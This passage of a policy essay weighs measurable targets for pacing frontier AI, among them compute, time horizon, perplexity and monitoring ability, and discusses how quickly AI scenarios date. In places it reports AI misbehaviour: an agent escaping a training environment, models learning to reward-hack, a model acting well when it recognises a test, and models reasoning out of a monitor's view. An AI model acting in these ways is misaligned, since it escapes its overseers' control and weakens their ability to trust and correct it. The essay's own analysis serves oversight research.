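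Researchers would still have to decide which policies belong in the layer. Kriegler and colleagues sorted climate policies by purpose, but many policies that affect AI have another purpose. For example, Hobbs and colleagues report that concerns about water temporarily stopped a data centre project in Chile. A storyline could include water policy and leave out AI policy, but controls on chip exports are harder to classify because governments may use them for trade, defence and AI at once. Researchers would also need to state how they assume rivals will react. For instance, China could match an American rule in one version of a scenario and not in another.

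The layer would be easier to describe in words than to quantify. Climate modellers can estimate how a carbon price changes emissions and how those emissions change the temperature, but no comparable model shows how much a testing rule would reduce the risk from frontier AI. *GATE* could be extended to estimate how much the rule would delay automation and reduce output, since its designers expect users to study policies such as taxes and subsidies. But none of its three parts includes accidents or misuse. Until someone adds them, the model could count the output lost to a safety rule but not any harm the rule prevents.

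## What an AI roadmap could aim at

Nobody has settled which quantity a model of AI risk should calculate, and a planner who works backwards from a goal has the same difficulty in choosing that goal. The second of the five premises is that the relevant actors could agree on a measurable target. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, began to argue in public about what that target might be.

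### Five tests

A target can support a pathway if it meets five conditions:

1. Outsiders can measure it.
2. It tracks the harm, so that meeting the target makes people safer.
3. The actors in the plan can steer it.
4. It is hard to game, meaning that nobody can easily improve the figure without reducing the danger.
5. Enough of the actors accept it.

The carbon budget does well on the first three, which is why climate planners can derive dates from it.

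A quantity that nobody can steer is useless as a target, though it may be worth forecasting. A target that doesn't track the harm is worse, because a government could reach every milestone while the danger grew. The fourth condition comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A laboratory gains nothing by distorting a figure that only its own researchers use, but it could gain a lot if a government used that figure to decide whether the laboratory may build its next model.

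Even the first condition is hard to meet for AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, points out that any governance based on AI capabilities depends on accurate evaluations of those capabilities, and warns that evaluations are not on track to play that role.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is fairly easy to estimate. If 20,000 chips each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 10¹⁹ a second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in about 116 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check the company's figure.

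California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use this measure, setting a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The threshold determines who has to follow the rules, but a plan could turn it into a target by capping training runs at that size.

Such a cap might not restrict anyone. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. Better algorithms now contribute so much to progress that training compute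 is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Lowering the cap would help only for a while. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year as methods improve, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate of improvement, lawmakers would have to lower it again before the end of the decade.

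Developers can also move compute out of the training run. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training use so much of it. A government could therefore limit all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say a definition of this use must meet two conditions. Limiting what it covers must slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to avoid the limit, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on what it covers.

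The simplest definition of a compute budget would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to their models. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Their preference is sensible, but the narrower definition makes a compute budget harder to administer than a carbon budget, because an inspector has to decide what each experiment is for.

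### Time horizon

Time horizon measures what a model can do, rather than the compute that goes into it. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to track progress. A government might aim, for example, to keep systems that can do more than a week's work off the market until inspectors know how to supervise them.

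A model's time horizon is more directly related to harm than compute is, because a system that works alone for a month can do more damage before anyone checks the results. But some dangerous tasks are short. A would-be attacker might be stuck on a question that an expert could answer in ten minutes, and a model wouldn't need a long time horizon to answer it.

The essay *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's benchmark measures several things at once. A clean test would vary only task length, but the benchmark's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long ones tend to require specialist skills, such as programming machine-learning systems. A model could therefore gain a longer time horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at sustained work. This may not matter for forecasting, as long as the mixture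 of skills improves steadily. It matters more if the benchmark is used to set a target, because a developer could stay under the limit by neglecting one skill while the model's ability to work alone in other fields kept growing.

Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. If testers want 20 tasks that each take a month, and three people to attempt each one, they must pay for five years of skilled work before they test any models. At some point the method stops working. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries.

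A developer usually learns a model's time horizon only after building the model, which is late if time horizon is used to limit what the developer may build. The developer can learn the model's perplexity earlier.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. A model that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1.

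When the probabilities differ, the calculation uses their geometric mean. Take a text of two words to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is again 4. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, researchers usually work with the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

They also call this quantity the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to lower its loss on a huge collection of text.

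OpenAI published its own figures on 22 November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next word rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at between 0.68 and 0.70, a typical probability of about 50 percent.

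In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques for making models useful harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should then be a better guide to where AI is going than progress on any one task. He proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety standards.

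Perplexity also stays useful for longer than an ordinary test. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the score. Perplexity must have a floor too, because nobody can predict every word, but models do not seem to have reached it. Developers can also measure perplexity right after pretraining, before the later stages that might make a model dangerous. It may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

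Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model is no better. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

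Loss also depends on the text it is measured on. OpenAI reports its loss on its own program code, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a different measure, so the two figures don't show which model predicts better. A shared limit would need a large shared text that no developer has trained on, and somebody trustworthy to keep it secret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of text.

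### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed using such a measure to restrain the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should give people as much power as possible over their own lives. Altman and Brockman see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

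Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two principles from Altman and Brockman. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin also reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

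They argue that without shared limits, a cautious developer falls behind. OpenAI says it bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. If every laboratory stopped at the same point, none would fall behind the others by doing so.

Under the proposal, a laboratory that couldn't show it was able to monitor its models would have to stop, so Downes goes too far in reading the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But it doesn't yet restrict any laboratory because, as Constantin notes, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

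The proposal also depends on a link between perplexity and ability that no one has established, whereas climate planners have an established link between CO2 and warming. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The scale also doesn't show where human experts fall, so planners can't use it to measure ability "relative to people".

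### Anthropic's reply

Four days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve with a critique. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees with OpenAI on the aim, which he describes as avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

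The loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for good results to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's models. The table gives their loss and score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
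|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points to the step from GPT-4o to o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

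Loss and capability scores don't change in a fixed ratio. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability.

A defender of perplexity can answer that o3 was trained when reinforcement learning on this scale was new, and that once every laboratory uses reinforcement learning heavily, differences between models may again depend more on pretraining. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan restates it, would base limits on loss "and other measurements", so the o3 example counts against relying on loss alone, not against everything OpenAI has suggested.

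The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business. A developer normally takes smaller and smaller steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. It could cut that phase short and make up the difference in reinforcement learning, or train partly on a different objective. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a worse figure wouldn't put them off. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a fair chance of catching a lie. Kaplan's argument seems right, and it matters more for a binding limit than for the voluntary ones that either company has in mind.

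The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a reward mistake in even one can teach a model to seek high scores in ways its developers didn't want. As evidence, he gives misaligned-behaviour scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that were post-trained at the same time. The score falls from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

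That evidence is weak, as he partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was in a test, which may be why it behaved well. The four models also differ in ability as well as size. Showing that a limit on pretraining would backfire would require comparing a small model that had heavy reinforcement learning with an equally capable large model that had less.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, and some evidence for it. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic has noticed that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan replies that the models that do the monitoring will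 improve as well. Neither company has measured which effect is larger, and the choice between limiting pretraining and limiting reinforcement learning depends a good deal on the answer.

### Measures closer to the danger

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add three measures: general capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people remain in it. These relate more directly to the danger than the loss does, though each has its own problems.

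For general capability, he suggests an index like the one in the table. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The index can therefore score a model that has taken only some of the tests, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. Analysts can also add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy. But the index rises as models become more useful as well as more dangerous, so capping it would also limit the benefits.

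The speed-up of AI research is closer to what both companies say they fear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of it at Anthropic. Capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. If a treaty had set the limit at twice the earlier rate, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was in breach.

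The ability to monitor models might be the best target of the three, since Altman and Brockman make their first threshold depend on it. Testers could plant 200 attempts at sabotage among a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitors catch. A government could then aim to catch 99 percent by a certain date and work backwards to the staff, access and research needed. Unlike a cap on capability, this target would not require anyone to give up a useful product. But testers can plant only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of, so monitors that catch 198 of the 200 may still miss a method that a more capable model invents.

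Particular misuses can be measured still more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. If 20 in 100 succeeded without the model and 50 in 100 with it, the model would have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. Some developers already list in their safety frameworks capabilities of this kind that they would treat as intolerable without safeguards. A limit on this increase in success rate tracks a specific harm far better than perplexity does, but it covers only that harm, and each test requires many people.

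### What existing roadmaps aim at

The best-known roadmaps for avoiding AI catastrophe aim to prevent a certain kind of system rather than to reach any of these figures. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, governments prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build international oversight that can withstand rivalry between states. Only in the third do people develop transformative AI that stays under human control. The plan is a pathway in the narrow sense because it has a target, an order of steps and a length of time.

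Chapter 8 of Aguirre's (2025) online essay *Keep the Future Human* likewise proposes a way to prevent anyone from building AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares four courses governments might take. It favours one in which countries build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them. In the other three, the United States races ahead with a national project, governments regulate lightly, or states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects.

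The goal of "no superintelligence" tracks the feared harm closely, and a planner can work backwards from it, but superintelligence is hard to measure in advance. By the time everyone agrees that a system is superintelligent, the plan has failed, so governments need a boundary well short of that point. They could base it on training compute, but the disclosure about the Claude models suggests that such a limit would miss some of the systems it was meant to catch. If they base it on what a system can do, they must again rely on time horizons and capability scores.

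Some groups have tried methods closer to those of climate planners. RAND held a backcasting workshop on AI in June 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop that combined scenarios with forecasts and actions. Combining them helps planners find the unlikely steps in a plan. If a plan needs an inspection treaty by 2028 and forecasters give that a 5 percent chance, the planner knows to work on that step or find another route.

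The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, despite its title, presents two scenarios. In one, developers concentrate on controllable tools instead of autonomous general systems. In the other, many groups develop AI in a decentralised way and prioritise defensive technologies. Both describe futures their authors would like, so they are good starting points for backcasting, but somebody would still have to work out the dated steps leading to them.

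Developers also have roadmaps, which can conflict with a government's aims. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. That goal meets most of the conditions for a target because it has a date, the company can steer towards it, and at least OpenAI accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have since become more cautious. They now expect that AI systems working with human researchers may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by that date, and they call for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. A government that wanted to prevent unsupervised self-improvement would have needed to include the original goal in its scenarios as an outcome that a leading developer was pursuing.

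### Deadlines for procedures

Governments have so far found it easier to set deadlines for procedures than for outcomes. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

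A deadline like this is easy to check, because each company either has an auditor by 1 January or doesn't. The companies can meet it and have agreed to it. It fails the second condition, because a company could hire an excellent auditor on time and still train a model that nobody can monitor. Companies can also game it by choosing a lenient auditor or giving a safety team no power to stop anything.

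*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November. Three are procedural, covering risk assessments, audits, and independent evaluators who work inside a company with the access of an employee. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a general commitment to pace the frontier. Only the speed limit needs a measured quantity, which the companies have yet to agree on.

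Time can serve as a crude substitute. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and he has suggested waiting some days before using a new model for AI research. Anyone with access can verify a delay, and a developer can't disguise a model that is already in use. But a six-week delay makes people safer only if somebody uses it to find and fix problems. Lorica notes that laboratories could also use the time to find better ways to train models, and a larger jump in capability would then follow the delay.

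Procedural deadlines are more useful as early steps in a pathway than as its target. Enforcing a limit on perplexity, or on anything else that happens inside a laboratory, requires auditors with access to the models. Altman made a similar connection when he said that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House agreement. Britain's yearly climate report to Parliament is also a procedure, and it has force because emissions are reported against a legal cap. AI auditors will not have an equivalent limit to report against when they start work.

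### Different futures, shared dangers

Even a perfect measure would not settle whether the fifth condition can be met, because states want different things from AI. One government may want to lead the world in it, another to protect jobs, and a third to keep control of what its citizens read. OpenAI observes in its November proposal that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems because these are vital to their security. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a common target, since the future that keeps one country safe may be the one its rival most wants to avoid.

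Governments need to agree only on what to avoid. The temperature limits in climate policy are targets of this kind. Countries that disagreed about nuclear power, economic growth and who should pay could still accept that the world should not warm by more than 2°C, and each could plan its own way to help meet that limit. In its 2025 recommendations, OpenAI asked governments to coordinate on AI-assisted bioterrorism and the implications of self-improving AI, which suggests two similar targets for AI. Probably no government would gain from an epidemic started by terrorists or from an AI system that no government controls.

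This reply is more persuasive for some dangers than for others. A state gives up little by keeping dangerous biological knowledge from terrorists, but it gives up more by slowing AI research, because the same research that could end in a loss of control might first bring a military advantage. Two governments that both fear a loss of control could still race towards it, because a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway gains little from holding back when the loss of control would harm it whoever caused it.

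Governments that agree on an outcome to avoid also need a way to check that others are avoiding it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons that nearly every state condemns, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing it. Some AI targets are much easier to check than others. Rival governments can learn something about each other's computing power from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images of data centres, but they would need access to the models to check perplexity, monitoring or help with biological attacks. Training compute is therefore the easiest target to verify from abroad, although it tracks the danger least well.

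## How fast AI scenarios go out of date

Even if rival governments agreed on a limit they could verify, such as one on training compute, the minister would still need scenarios of the world under that limit. Her licensing law takes three years to put into effect, so if she decides in December 2026, she will have working inspectors in December 2029. The third premise is that AI scenarios stay valid for those three years.

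People who doubt that the distinction can help governments plan for frontier AI usually point to how quickly AI changes. Speed alone would be manageable, but it often comes with two worse problems.

### Speed, uncertainty and jumps

A planner who knows that a quantity doubles every three months can work out its value for any date. If she knows only that the doubling time is between three and seven months, she can't. After three years, the quantity would have grown about 4,000-fold at the shorter doubling time and about 35-fold at the longer one. Growth this fast is unpredictable when the doubling time is uncertain, even if the growth is smooth.

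Change is discontinuous when it comes in one large step. Some steps are predictable, such as a tax rate change on a date the government has announced. Steps are troublesome when there was no sign of them in past data, because no extrapolation would have included them.

Scenario writers can deal with fast change by updating their numbers, and with an uncertain rate of change by writing several scenarios with different rates, as both GO-Science and the OECD did. An unforeseen jump can be a bigger problem because it can make a scenario's basic story wrong. If a new training method let a small company match the largest ones, updating the numbers would not fix a scenario about two dominant suppliers.

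### How long it takes to make a set

The climate scenarios used in the IPCC's last assessment took from 2015 to 2020 to go from emissions data to finished climate model runs. By then, as Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge, the first five projected years had already passed and the projections were "somewhat outdated". Researchers who study floods and harvests could not start until they had the model output, so the IPCC's working group on impacts could make only limited use of the scenarios.

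Work on the current set of climate scenarios began with a meeting in Reading in June 2023, and the design appeared in April 2026. Consultation took up much of that time, and included two webinars, a review by about 80 people and an open review for scientists and other users. The first full climate model runs were not due to start until that spring.

| Scenario set | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
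| Previous climate set | Emissions data, 2015 | Climate model runs, 2020 | About 60 |
| Current climate set | First meeting, June 2023 | Design published, April 2026 | 34 |
| First British AI set | Evidence gathering, April 2023 | Published, April 2025 | 24 |
| CFG's AI set | August 2024 | Published, July 2025 | 11 |

The British figure overstates how long the work took because it includes a 15-month wait for publication. GO-Science gathered its evidence between April and September 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit, and dated the scenarios January 2024. They were replaced in June 2026, 14 months after publication. CFG revised its drafts to keep up with events and stopped adding new material in April 2025, eight months after it started. An AI scenario set can therefore take less than a year to make, though a quick one gets less of the outside review that makes climate scenarios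 credible to so many users.

Delay also matters more when a scenario covers a short period. The previous climate set lost five of its 85 years, or about 6 percent. The first British AI set ran only to 2030, so the 19 months between the end of evidence gathering and publication used up more than a fifth of the period it covered. Climate scenarios also diverge slowly at first. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect emissions in their seven scenarios to stay within a fairly narrow range until 2030, so a reader who gets them a year late misses little.

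### Eleven doublings

GO-Science reports that the time horizon of frontier models, at a success rate of about 50 percent, rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the time horizon grew 180-fold. The number of doublings is

log₂(720 / 4) = log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5.

Seven and a half doublings in 23 months is about one every three months. At that rate, the length of tasks that models can do would double eleven times during the climate researchers' 34-month design cycle, increasing by a factor of 2,048. A team that began work when models could do four-minute tasks would publish when models could do tasks of more than three working weeks.

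That calculation depends on its starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If we count from that release, the same 180-fold growth took 35 months, and the doubling time is 4.7 months.

Other estimates vary even more. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025 and 210 days over the longer run. The newest estimate comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

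| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 34 months |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science's figures, March 2024 to February 2026 | 3.1 months | About 2,000-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | About 700-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 4.4 months | About 200-fold |
| Long-run trend, as of 2025 | 6.9 months | About 30-fold |

All four rows describe smooth growth, but the top one ends about 70 times higher than the bottom one. For scenario writers, the doubling time is the main uncertainty, more than whether the trend continues.

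Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20 percent chance that it would pass about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this forecast far too conservative. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. A model with a time horizon above 8 hours arrived about six months later.

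These errors look smaller when measured in months than as multiples. If a quantity doubles every four months, a forecast of half the true value is four months behind. A three-year plan can accommodate that lag, but if the forecaster has the growth rate wrong, the error grows every year.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the answers. The people who set the times are skilled but new to the project, like freelancers. An employee who knows the code would usually be faster, so a task that METR rates at 12 hours may take that employee much less time.

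The fifty percent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measurements also become less reliable as models improve. In January 2026 METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model that February, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first reported 14.5 hours and lowered the figure in March after finding a statistical mistake, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. It then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant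 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which still concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The doubling time is less uncertain than the individual time horizons. With 5.3 hours in place of 12 in the earlier calculation, the doubling time is 3.6 months, and with 66 hours it is 2.3. A twelvefold difference in the model's time horizon changes the doubling time by a factor of only 1.6, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar pattern by varying the human completion times, which are expert estimates for the 29 percent of tasks where METR had no usable measurement. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor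 of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the trend.

A more basic complaint is that tests with checkable answers are a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found weaknesses outside checkable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none useful.

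The effect on scenarios depends on whether the gap between test results and real work is stable. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would follow the same curve as the tests about a year and a half later, and planners could simply shift the dates. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, scenarios about jobs and the economy will go out of date more slowly than scenarios about test performance. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence for either view.

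### Has AI progress come in jumps?

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test released in March 2026, looks like a good example of a jump. At the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the test's environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

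Nearly 30 points of OpenAI's result therefore came from the setup. Most of the rise remains, and going from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months is a very large change. But a score can rise sharply while the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose a model starts at 1 percent in March and its odds of success multiply by 2.1 every month. Its monthly scores would be 1, 2, 4, 9, 16, 29, 46, 65 and 79 percent. It would gain 15 points by July and 63 more by November, and anyone looking only at the scores would think progress had sped up in the summer. The March and November scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the real path looked like this.

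All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect. If a model adds two long numbers and gets each of the ten digits in the answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it gets 11 percent of the sums right, at 90 percent it gets 35 percent, and at 99 percent it gets 90 percent. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly when a tester marks only whole answers, even if accuracy per digit improves gradually. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first British set, also used arithmetic as its example of an "emergent" ability, and described the idea of emergence as disputed.

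Even the time horizon's scale can mislead. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects how to interpret the 180-fold growth in GO-Science's figures, because nearly three of its seven and a half doublings fall below 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

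These arguments show that many apparent jumps come from how performance is measured, but they shouldn't reassure policymakers too much. An attack that fails unless all ten of its steps succeed is itself all-or-nothing, so the danger rises as suddenly as the score for whole sums. This is a reason to track the separate steps, which may give warning while the overall success rate is still close to zero.

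The evidence on time horizons points to smooth growth so far. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate itself increases. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress in 2025 but no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. In 2026 the pace appears to have increased. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's study of Anthropic, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. An acceleration will make a scenario that extends the old rate fail in much the same way as a jump would.

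Outsiders may also learn of a change late. AI scenario writers would need to know how much of a laboratory's research its models are doing, and they depend on the laboratory to tell them, whereas climate researchers can find out how much coal a country burned. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

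Some of the clearest breaks have had little to do with test scores. GO-Science cites the Chinese firm DeepSeek's release in January 2025 of a system trained at a fraction of Western competitors' costs, and the United States' turn from safety towards growth. Extending the trend in time horizons would not have predicted either change.

### Checking the 2023 British scenarios

The first British set is one of the few sets of AI scenarios that can be tested against events. GO-Science wrote it quickly and warned that parts might soon be out of date. It described five futures for 2030 and listed developments it expected in all of them.

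| What the 2023 set assumed | What had happened by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving, with no immediate shortage of computing power or data | Rapid improvement, with much longer tasks | Held |
| A few large companies stay at or near the frontier | The market is still highly concentrated | Held |
| More general systems are harder to evaluate | METR reports the same difficulty | Held |
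| Academia and open-source groups can't match the leaders' funding | Chinese firms with money of their own lead in open-weight models | Partly missed |
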